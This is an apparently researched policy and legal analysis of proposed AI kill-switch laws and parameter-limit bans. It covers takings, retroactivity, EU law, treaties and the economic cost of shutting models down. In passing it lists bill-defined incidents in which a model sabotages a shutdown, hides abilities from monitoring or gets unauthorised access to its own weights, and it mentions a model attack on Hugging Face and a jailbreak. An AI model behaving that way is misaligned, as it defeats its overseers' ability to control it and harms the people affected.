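($100 million ÷ $3) × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about eight times the estimate of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Mistral Large 4. Large 4 has more than a trillion parameters, but the bill would probably not cover it unless Mistral spent far more on experiments than on the final training run. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more of it, so ever larger models will fall outside the bill unless DHS revises the figure.

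Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The sponsors also list throttling, or slowing the model down, as a required ability, but the bill only requires DHS to consider it when writing the rules, as part of a graduated response to an emerging risk. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

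DHS could give an emergency order only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and only if it found that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
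- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last kind is very broad because models often do things nobody intended. The main protection against overuse is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

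A company that receives an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and if DHS did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Because the company would have to preserve the weights, DHS could use this power to suspend a model but not to carry out the destruction that Stop AI demands.

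The ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day, rising to up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher maximum would be more than 14 times that revenue. DHS must hold a hearing before it imposes either penalty, and companies get 30 days to correct trivial or technical violations.

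The bill may not cover either of the cases its sponsors say it addresses, the Fable 5 case and the attack on Hugging Face. An incident must occur outside "structured testing", but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Fable 5 jailbreak does not clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, as the wording suggests, the bill would also not have covered Fable 5 because the model had been on sale for only three days and earned nothing in 2025.

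National Law Review warns that, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government could treat a software company as a supply-chain risk simply because it can cut off access. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have that ability, so Congress might want to state that complying with the Act is not in itself a risk.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Both men oppose slowing AI development in general.

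### Other bills and orders

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power might not cover a finished model. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

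Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill largely addresses that concern.

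A week later Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered new safeguards for the AI systems the state buys. MeriTalk reports that the state will consider a kill switch for certain systems. Like the Pentagon, Oregon would be acting as a customer, so its order would not affect anyone else's use of a model.

### Could these powers enforce a parameter limit?

The closest existing power could be the Commerce Department's control over exports. Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could use a category for newly controlled items to publish technical criteria for AI models of concern. Parameter count could be one of those criteria. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 similarly set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute for the weights of closed models. But the control would apply only to exports.

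The European Commission can consider parameter count when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, but it would still have to show that withdrawing the model was necessary and appropriate. It would struggle to defend withdrawing Large 4 merely for having 1.05 trillion parameters. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, DHS might be able to include a parameter count in its definition of a covered system, but it could still order a shutdown only after an incident.

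A ban based on size alone would therefore need new legislation. Its supporters can argue that existing powers come too late, since an authority usually has to wait for evidence of danger or wrongdoing. But acting earlier would mean shutting down models that nobody has any evidence against. On the public record so far, Mistral's Large 4 is one such model, and Mistral would lose it without having broken any rule.

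## Can a law reach models that were lawful when they were trained?

The US Congress could probably ban a company from running a model that it had trained lawfully, but could not punish the company for having trained it. The result seems to be much the same under European law if the ban gives owners time to adjust and is based on evidence of a real risk. Forcing owners to delete their models is harder to defend, and a government might have to compensate them. No court seems to have ruled on a size limit for AI models, so the legal arguments rely mostly on cases about breweries, eagle feathers, guns and encryption software.

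### Past training and present use

The company in the earlier example finished a trillion-parameter model in 2025, before a 2027 law set a lower limit. If prosecutors charged it over the training, they would lose. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, and it is settled that these include laws that make a crime of something that was innocent when the person did it. Justice Samuel Chase put such laws first on his list of ex post facto laws in Calder v. Bull (1798). Calder also confined the rule to criminal punishment, so legislatures have more freedom to make civil laws retroactive.

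But if the company ran the model in 2028, it would be breaking a law already in force. The same reasoning covers a ban on keeping the weights. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), a man in Georgia had lawfully bought liquor for use at home before the state banned possessing it. The Supreme Court held that this was not retroactive punishment, because the state was punishing him for keeping the liquor after the ban. Keeping a file of weights after a ban is closely analogous.

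For civil laws, the main case is Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994). Courts ask whether a law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, they presume that Congress did not intend it to apply to those events unless the statute clearly says so. The Court gave the example of a gambling ban that harms somebody who has already started to build a casino. The ban is not retroactive, because it applies only to gambling after it takes effect. A developer who has already trained a model is in much the same position under a ban on operating it.

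Landgraf is a rule for reading statutes, so Congress can override it with explicit wording. A ban on "use" would probably cover old models without such wording, but a fee for every large model a company had ever trained would need it. A careful drafter would still write that the ban applies regardless of when a model was trained.

### Would the government owe compensation?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In five Supreme Court cases, the result depended largely on what the owners still had.

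| Case | What the law did | What the owner had left | A taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugler v. Kansas (1887) | banned brewing, including in a brewery built when beer was legal | the building, worth $2,500 instead of $10,000 | no |
| Miller v. Schoene (1928) | ordered owners to cut down cedars that spread disease to apple orchards | the timber | no |
| Andrus v. Allard (1979) | banned the sale of eagle feathers, even in objects older than the law | the right to keep, display or give away the objects | no |
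| Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) | barred building on two beach lots bought for $975,000 | almost nothing of economic value | yes, unless older property law already ruled out the building |
| Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) | made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government | the rest of the crop | yes |

Mugler is the closest of these to an operating ban. The Court held that forbidding a harmful use of property does not take the property, even if it loses most of its value. Miller supports compulsory deletion, since the Court allowed Virginia to order owners to destroy their cedar trees. But Virginia had evidence that the cedars carried a disease, whereas a size limit would apply to a model without any finding about that model.

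A developer would rely on Lucas, since a model that nobody may run has no obvious economic use. But the Court wrote that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. Judges have disagreed about whether the Lucas rule covers anything except land. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes Philip Morris v. Reilly, a federal appeals case about a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. Two judges found a taking, for different reasons. One thought disclosure wiped out the whole property right, while the other would have kept the Lucas rule for land and relied on a looser test.

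This looser test, from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York (1978), would probably decide a developer's claim too. It weighs three things:

- The economic loss. Losing a flagship model could cost billions of dollars, but a court might compare the loss with the value of the whole company, which would keep its chips, staff and smaller models.
- The owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that regulation was in its infancy when Elon Musk's company xAI developed its training methods, so it could not reasonably assume that none would follow. A developer could answer that expecting some regulation is different from expecting a total ban on finished products.
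- The character of the government's action. A general safety rule looks more like the Kansas beer ban than like a seizure.

Marien's *TakeTok* (2025) examines the 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and concludes that such a ban requires no compensation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that Sanders's plan to seize half the stock of the major AI companies would be a taking. Under that plan the government would acquire the property, whereas an operating ban would only stop its use.

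### Weights as trade secrets

Musser explains that a mathematical process produces model weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. The remaining protection is trade secret law. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, some of it while the law promised secrecy. The Court held that the agency had to compensate Monsanto if it used the data covered by that promise to approve competitors' products.

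An operating ban does not reveal the weights, so Monsanto does not apply directly. Monsanto matters more for inspections and for a rule that makes developers hand over their weights. Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising secrecy in advance, although some scholars think a government is not allowed to require a company to give up its secrets in return for a licence.

Musser's account also implies that developers of open-weight models may have the weakest claim, because their weights are no longer secret. Mistral, for example, published the weights of Large 4, so it would have trouble identifying any intellectual property that a ban had taken from it.

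The closest AI case is xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. The court did not decide what would happen if a law destroyed a model's value.

### Magazines and bump stocks

California's ban on gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds is a close parallel, because it sets a numerical limit and applies to magazines people already own. Owners had to sell them, move them out of the state, hand them to the police or modify them to hold ten rounds, according to RWG Law's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Ban on Large-Capacity Firearm Magazines* (2021). In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the ban was not a taking on its face. According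 to the summary in Justia's *Duncan v. Bonta*, the court reasoned that the government acquired nothing and that owners who could sell or modify their magazines had not lost all economic use of them. The court reaffirmed that result in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025).

The owner of a banned model might be unable to bring it under the limit or sell it abroad. If the limit applies to the number of parameters during training, deleting some afterward would not make the model legal. The owner could sell it abroad only if export controls allowed the sale and the buyer's country had no ban of its own. A worldwide treaty would eliminate that market, so the owner's claim to compensation would grow stronger as more countries joined.

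The Californian owners ask the Supreme Court in their *Petition and Appendix* (2025) whether a state may make people give up lawfully acquired property without paying them for it. By late October 2026 the justices had considered the petition at more than 24 conferences without deciding whether to hear it, according to The Western Journal's *Ban That's Swept Up Countless Gun Owners Could Finally Perish*. If they take up that question, their ruling could matter more to an operating ban than any so far.

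Two other gun cases are less relevant because they concern the right to bear arms, which no court has extended to AI models. In July 2026 the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's magazine ban by ten votes to five, as AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Split Could Push California Magazine Ban Before Supreme Court* (2026) reports. On 2 December the Supreme Court heard arguments about bans on AR-15 rifles, with a decision expected around the end of June, according to WPXI's *Supreme Court seems split on whether to strike down assault weapons bans* (2026).

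The federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, failed for a different reason. In 2018 the government reclassified them as machine guns and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. Owners lost a takings case in a federal appeals court in 2021, but in Garland v. Cargill (2024) the Supreme Court threw out the rule because bump stocks did not meet the statute's definition of a machine gun. An agency that based a parameter limit on an older law would run the same risk. Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could restrict models. Scher co-wrote the MIRI agreement, so he is not neutral.

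### Deletion, sealing and payment

Sealing the weights is less drastic than deleting them, but it may carry more legal risk. If the owner must hand the only copy to a regulator, the measure resembles the raisin programme in Horne, under which the government took possession of the goods. Deletion gives the government nothing, so it is closer to the destruction of the diseased cedars. No court has decided which analogy applies to software. A law could reduce the risk by letting the owner keep the sealed copy on its premises and retain legal ownership, while the regulator holds part of the key.

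Legislators could also create a procedure for claiming compensation. In the tobacco case, Musser notes, the court struck down the whole statute because it had no such procedure, whereas in Monsanto the Supreme Court accepted one that sent companies to arbitration first. A shutdown law with such a procedure would be more likely to survive a court challenge, though it could be very expensive. In an emergency the government can sometimes take property without paying, but that exception would fit a model that was attacking hospitals better than one that was only large.

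### Do the weights or the answers count as speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit found in 1999 that the source code was protected speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court did not extend this protection to object code, the version meant for machines, and it later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. In Junger v. Daley (2000) another appeals court also protected source code, but held that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

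Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, because engineers discuss algorithms as text while nobody discusses a trillion parameters one at a time. Comparing weights to object code in this way is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is a harder question. People use models to write, and the amendment also protects their right to receive information. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

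A parameter limit is content-neutral because it does not depend on what a model writes. Even if the First Amendment applies, courts would therefore ask only whether the limit serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law and upheld it under this kind of test. A law that banned models for giving particular answers could face a much stricter test.

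Opponents could point to Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983). Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, with an exemption so large that only a few big papers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, partly because it fell on so few publishers. Opponents could compare it to a limit that affects only three or four AI companies, although a government could argue that larger models are more dangerous, which Minnesota could not argue about larger newspapers. Mark and Scher also warn that an outright ban is closer than a licensing system to a prior restraint, a prohibition on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow.

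A limit of 500 million parameters would leave people almost no chat models to write with, so the government would have to explain why it needed a limit that low.

### Is a size limit rational?

Constitutional due process requires a law to be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. This test is easy for ordinary economic regulation to pass because courts accept any conceivable justification, even one the legislature never considered, and don't require a numerical limit to be exact. Mark and Scher find no constitutional right to technological innovation that would trigger a stricter test.

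A developer could argue that a parameter limit is irrational because small models such as Phi-3-mini have caught up with much larger ones. It could add that experts prefer other measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and reports that several researchers would rather limit training compute. These arguments probably wouldn't persuade an American judge, because size has some connection with capability and a law can be rational without using the best measure available.

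A clear limit would also help the government, because due process requires a criminal law to give fair warning. An owner can count a model's parameters before deciding whether to run it. A ban on "superintelligence" would give much less warning.

Procedural due process could cause more trouble. Mark and Scher discuss Bell v. Burson (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after a crash without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing before the suspension. Under a parameter limit, the hearing could be short, because the parties would argue only about how many parameters the model has and how to count them. If the danger is immediate, the hearing can come after the shutdown.

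Regulators would also have to treat companies alike. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner, but only 15 feet from her neighbours, before connecting her to the water supply. The Court let her sue because the difference looked irrational. A regulator that shut down one company's trillion-parameter model but left a rival's running could face the same claim.

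### European law

Under EU law too, a new rule normally cannot take effect before its publication, but it can apply at once to the future effects of an existing situation. The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who relied on precise assurances from the authorities. The Court of Justice held in Delacre (1990) that it does not protect a general hope that the law will stay the same. The AI Act's transition period for older models gives their providers time to comply with that Act, but it contains no assurance that a later law will exempt those models.

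A sudden ban would be legally riskier. In CNTA (1975) the Court found that the Commission had acted unlawfully by ending a payment scheme for exporters immediately, without protecting deals already under way. A shutdown law with a transition period of several months would be much safer, unless the danger was too urgent to allow one.

Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property. It requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property, but lets the state regulate its use in the general interest. An operating ban looks like regulation of use. For an order to delete a model, the best precedent is Booker Aquaculture (2003), in which Scottish fish farmers had to destroy diseased stock. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle them to compensation.

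Proportionality is the harder test in Europe. A measure must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. Mistral could argue that safety tests, a licence or better safeguards would protect the public without banning Large 4. It could add that banning Large 4 while allowing an equally capable smaller model is inconsistent. These arguments are much stronger under EU law than under the American rationality test.

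The EU legislature would argue that the courts give it wide discretion and that it does not have to wait for a disaster. In Pfizer (2002), EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that it made human infections harder to treat. But they also held that a precautionary ban cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. There is now some evidence that the most capable models, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, are dangerous, but it is much harder to find evidence that every model above a given size is. No European court has considered whether a model's size would be enough to justify a ban.

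### Claims by foreign investors

Many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration instead of suing in that government's courts. The investor usually claims that the government expropriated its investment or treated it unfairly. Tribunals do not have to follow earlier awards, so the results are hard to predict.

Governments have won some cases over safety bans. Methanex, a Canadian company, demanded $970 million from the United States after California banned a petrol additive made with its product. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2005, reasoning that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is normally not an expropriation, unless the government had promised the investor not to regulate.

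After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany ordered nuclear plants to close earlier than planned, and the Swedish utility Vattenfall took the government to arbitration. In 2021 Germany settled its disputes with four utilities for about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. The tribunal never ruled on the merits, so the case is better evidence of what such a claim can cost than of how a tribunal would apply the law. Germany had extended the plants' permitted output only months before the disaster, which strengthened the companies' claim that they had relied on the government.

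Whether an AI investor could bring a claim under a treaty depends on its nationality. GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, could in principle use the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States, although it lets the United States invoke its security interests. American shareholders in Mistral have no equivalent treaty to use against France. ASML, a Dutch shareholder in Mistral, could not use one either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Achmea (2018) that investment treaty arbitration between an EU investor and an EU country is incompatible with EU law.

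### How a treaty would bind a company

A treaty binds the countries that join it, but a company would normally have to obey the ban only once those countries had put it into their own law. The Campaign for AI Safety allowed for this in its competition brief by asking for national laws with criminal penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each member to pass criminal laws, and the US Congress did so in 1998.

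Countries differ in how they give a treaty force in domestic law. In Britain, a treaty changes the rights of private companies only when Parliament passes an Act. In France, a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, but prosecutors would still need French legislation that defined the crime and its penalty. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that courts cannot enforce even an approved treaty as domestic law unless Congress passes a statute or the treaty was meant to take effect directly. A new crime of running a large model would almost certainly need a statute.

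Even if a treaty required the ban, a developer could still bring constitutional claims, either demanding compensation or challenging the ban as a restriction on speech. In Reid v. Covert (1957) the Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in Kadi (2008), when it annulled an EU measure that carried out a United Nations asset freeze without respecting fundamental rights.

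Lowering the limit later would raise the problem again, because each reduction would catch models that developers had built to comply with the previous limit. Those developers would have a better claim than anyone who trained a model before the first law, since they could say that the government had told them what size was allowed. Scholefield and colleagues note that people proposing treaties expect compute thresholds to need regular revision, and cite a suggestion to revise them as often as every couple of months. A parameter limit would need revision too. In the United States, a vote by a treaty's members might not be enough to change the limit. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it.

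## What would a shutdown cost, and how have other bans treated what already existed?

The cost of a shutdown depends mainly on where the limit is and how good the models below it are. A limit of 500 million parameters would end most of the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. With a limit of a trillion, many of their customers could switch to a smaller model. Governments that banned other dangerous goods had the existing ones destroyed, let them wear out, exempted them or bought them back. All four methods relied on owners being unable to copy the goods for free, which they can do with a model.

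### Revenue, users and the level of the limit

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on the company's filing for its planned share sale. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both figures are probably unaudited, because OpenAI is private and Anthropic, as an American company preparing to sell shares, needs an audit only of its annual accounts. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

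At the third-quarter rate, the two companies would earn about $108 billion a year:

4 × ($16.96 billion + $10 billion) ≈ $108 billion

This sum is rough because the companies count revenue differently, and reports about OpenAI conflict. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives annualized revenue of about $50 billion for both late September and late November, but Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September.

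ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic depends more on businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

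How much of the $108 billion would disappear depends on how well the permitted models could replace the banned ones. Nobody has measured this, so the replacement shares in the table are guesses, meant only to show how much the limit matters.

| Limit | What customers could still use | Value replaced (assumed) | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 parameters | large models such as GLM-5.4, with 750 billion | 80% | $22 billion |
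| 70 billion | models that run on a good desktop computer | 40% | $65 billion |
| 500 million | simple classifiers and a few tiny chat models | 5% | $103 billion |

The first row is the least certain, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' sizes secret. If none of their models has a trillion parameters, the companies would lose nothing at that limit.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of loss. It leaves out the value of ChatGPT to the billion or so people who use it for free. But it overstates the loss in other ways, because customers would spend the money on something else and developers would no longer pay to run the models. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

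Investors and suppliers would lose most under a low limit. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It could use that computing for smaller models under a trillion-parameter limit, but would have little to run on it under a limit of 500 million. If it then could not pay, suppliers such as Amazon and Google would share the loss. In November, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion and OpenAI was seeking $1.25 trillion. These valuations already reflect future revenue, so adding them to the yearly losses would count the same money twice.

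### What happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o

The best evidence of how users react to losing a model comes from GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying users within days because users protested. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

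The 0.1 percent share probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and ChatGPT sometimes moved sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had picked GPT-4o. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the August protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user, who ran a creative business with the model's help, called its removal without notice "a huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that users writing in Japanese were upset too, including one who reported crying all morning.

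Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent said the alternatives were not good enough. Only 2 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes part of users' anger to the newer model's colder personality.

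These posts cannot show how common such feelings were. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset. But the protest made OpenAI reverse its decision, even though GPT-5 was available to everyone. A government should expect a much larger reaction to a limit of 500 million parameters, because users would lose nearly every chat model at once and developers could not legally restore them.

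OpenAI used the six months after its reversal to make GPT-5's successors warmer and easier to customise. This suggests that a transition period helps if users get a better replacement during it. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model attuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, a government that waits may face stronger opposition later.

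### Hospitals, software, cyber defence and safety research

Stop AI proposes a phase-out to keep infrastructure from collapsing. That is a sensible precaution given the group's limit of 10^12 FLOP, which would cover even the networks that banks use to detect fraud. A parameter limit would allow many of these systems. For example, ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images such as medical scans, has about 26 million parameters and would be legal under any limit discussed so far.

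Hospitals would mainly lose software that writes and summarises. The Permanente Medical Group in California used AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into notes, for about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. The group estimated that the scribes saved doctors nearly 16,000 hours. That is only about 22 seconds per visit, so its hospitals could manage without them. Speech recognition would also get worse under the lowest limit. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters, and a hospital that switched to the version with 244 million would get more transcription errors.

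Existing software would keep running, but programmers would lose a tool that many now use to maintain it. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Engineers who had to repair such code by hand would work more slowly, and some security fixes might come late. Stop AI's proposal would cause a much bigger problem, because the group also wants all existing AI-generated text destroyed, which, read literally, includes code.

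Cyber defenders would need a temporary exemption, at least to finish repairing the flaws large models had already found. Safety researchers would need one too, because they have to run large models to learn how such models deceive people or escape controls, and small models may not behave the same way.

### Is the harm avoided larger than the cost?

Supporters of a ban would accept these losses because they are comparing them with human extinction. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". Suppose a ban costs $108 billion a year, and value each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. The ban is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by at least:

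$108 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × $1 million) ≈ 0.000013, or about 1 in 76,000

That reduction is very small, and anyone who thinks today's models might kill everyone would probably expect a ban to achieve more. But the reduction has to come from switching off existing models, beyond what a training ban would achieve. Nearly a year before the Hugging Face attack, Scher (2025) wrote in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If he was right, an operating ban would have added almost no safety, and even $22 billion a year would have been too much.

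The cost could be much higher than the lost revenue. About 60 million people die each year. If large models could speed up medical research enough to prevent 1 percent of those deaths, shutting them down would lead to 600,000 more deaths a year. Valuing each life at $1 million adds $600 billion to the yearly cost. To be worth the total cost, the ban would have to reduce the yearly risk by about 1 in 12,000.

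Nobody can measure risks this small. An opponent could equally claim that the ban would raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 50,000, for instance because nuclear powers might fight over enforcement. Multiplying an unmeasured probability by eight billion lives can therefore justify opposite policies. The matter would be easier to settle with evidence that models above the limit could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

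### Would everyone move abroad?

A ban in one country would send some users to foreign services. When Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians quickly increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. An American who lost access to a trillion-parameter model could do the same, or use a Chinese company's website.

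Developers could also move abroad. They could send the weights in hours unless export controls stopped them, but moving the computing would take longer. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). However, a company that only wanted to run a finished model could rent existing servers.

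Proposers reply that this is why they want a treaty. Scher argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the agreement has to be global. Scher and colleagues would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Stop AI would begin in the United States, where it says all the leading companies are, and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments. It cites a 2023 poll in which 67 percent of Americans supported limits on powerful models even if the country risked falling behind China.

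The reply makes sense for a danger that crosses borders, but it implies that a national ban would do little against that danger. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A national ban is more useful against local harms, such as a hospital's reliance on a faulty model, because it works against them whatever other countries do.

Countries in a treaty could also discourage others from staying out by restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. The equivalent for AI would be to stop selling chips to countries that allow the banned models.

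### Four earlier bans

The figures in the table come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the UN Environment Programme, the US firearms bureau (ATF) and New Zealand's Auditor-General.

| Ban | What happened to existing items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | countries declared them and destroyed them under inspection | all 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed by July 2023 |
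| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | production stopped in stages, and existing equipment ran on | nearly 99 percent of the banned substances phased out |
| US machine-gun ban, 1986 | owners could keep or sell guns already registered | about 176,000 guns still legal for civilians to trade in 2016 |
| New Zealand gun ban, 2019 | the government bought and destroyed them | about 61,000 guns collected for roughly NZ$120 million |

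The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for Stop AI's demand that models be destroyed. Members had ten years to destroy their weapons, but the United States, the last to finish, took 26. Some declarations were also incomplete. Syria declared its stocks in 2013, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Unlike destroying a shell, deleting a model achieves nothing if somebody has kept a copy. Scher adds that most people agree chemical weapons are dangerous but do not yet agree that AI is, and that AI is far more useful.

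The Montreal Protocol resembles a ban on training, because it phased out production of ozone-depleting chemicals but let owners keep using their old refrigerators. Use of the chemicals then declined as the refrigerators wore out. Models do not wear out, and their owners can put them on more servers at any time, so a ban on training new models would not end the use of existing ones. Cheating is also harder to detect with models. Scientists noticed illegal production of one banned gas in eastern China by measuring the air, but running a model leaves nothing similar to measure.

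AI is also a bigger industry than the one that made CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher compares the CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock value, but the first figure is yearly sales and the second is the value of a company. The $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic bring in is a fairer comparison, and it is about 11 times the CFC market, or roughly four times after inflation.

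The American machine-gun law exempted guns that civilians had lawfully registered before 19 May 1986. No more guns can be added to that supply, and they now sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. An exemption for existing AI models would restrict much less, because the owner of one exempt model could run it on a thousand more servers. The exemption would need to cap the number of servers or the total computation. Exempting existing models would also protect their owners from new competitors.

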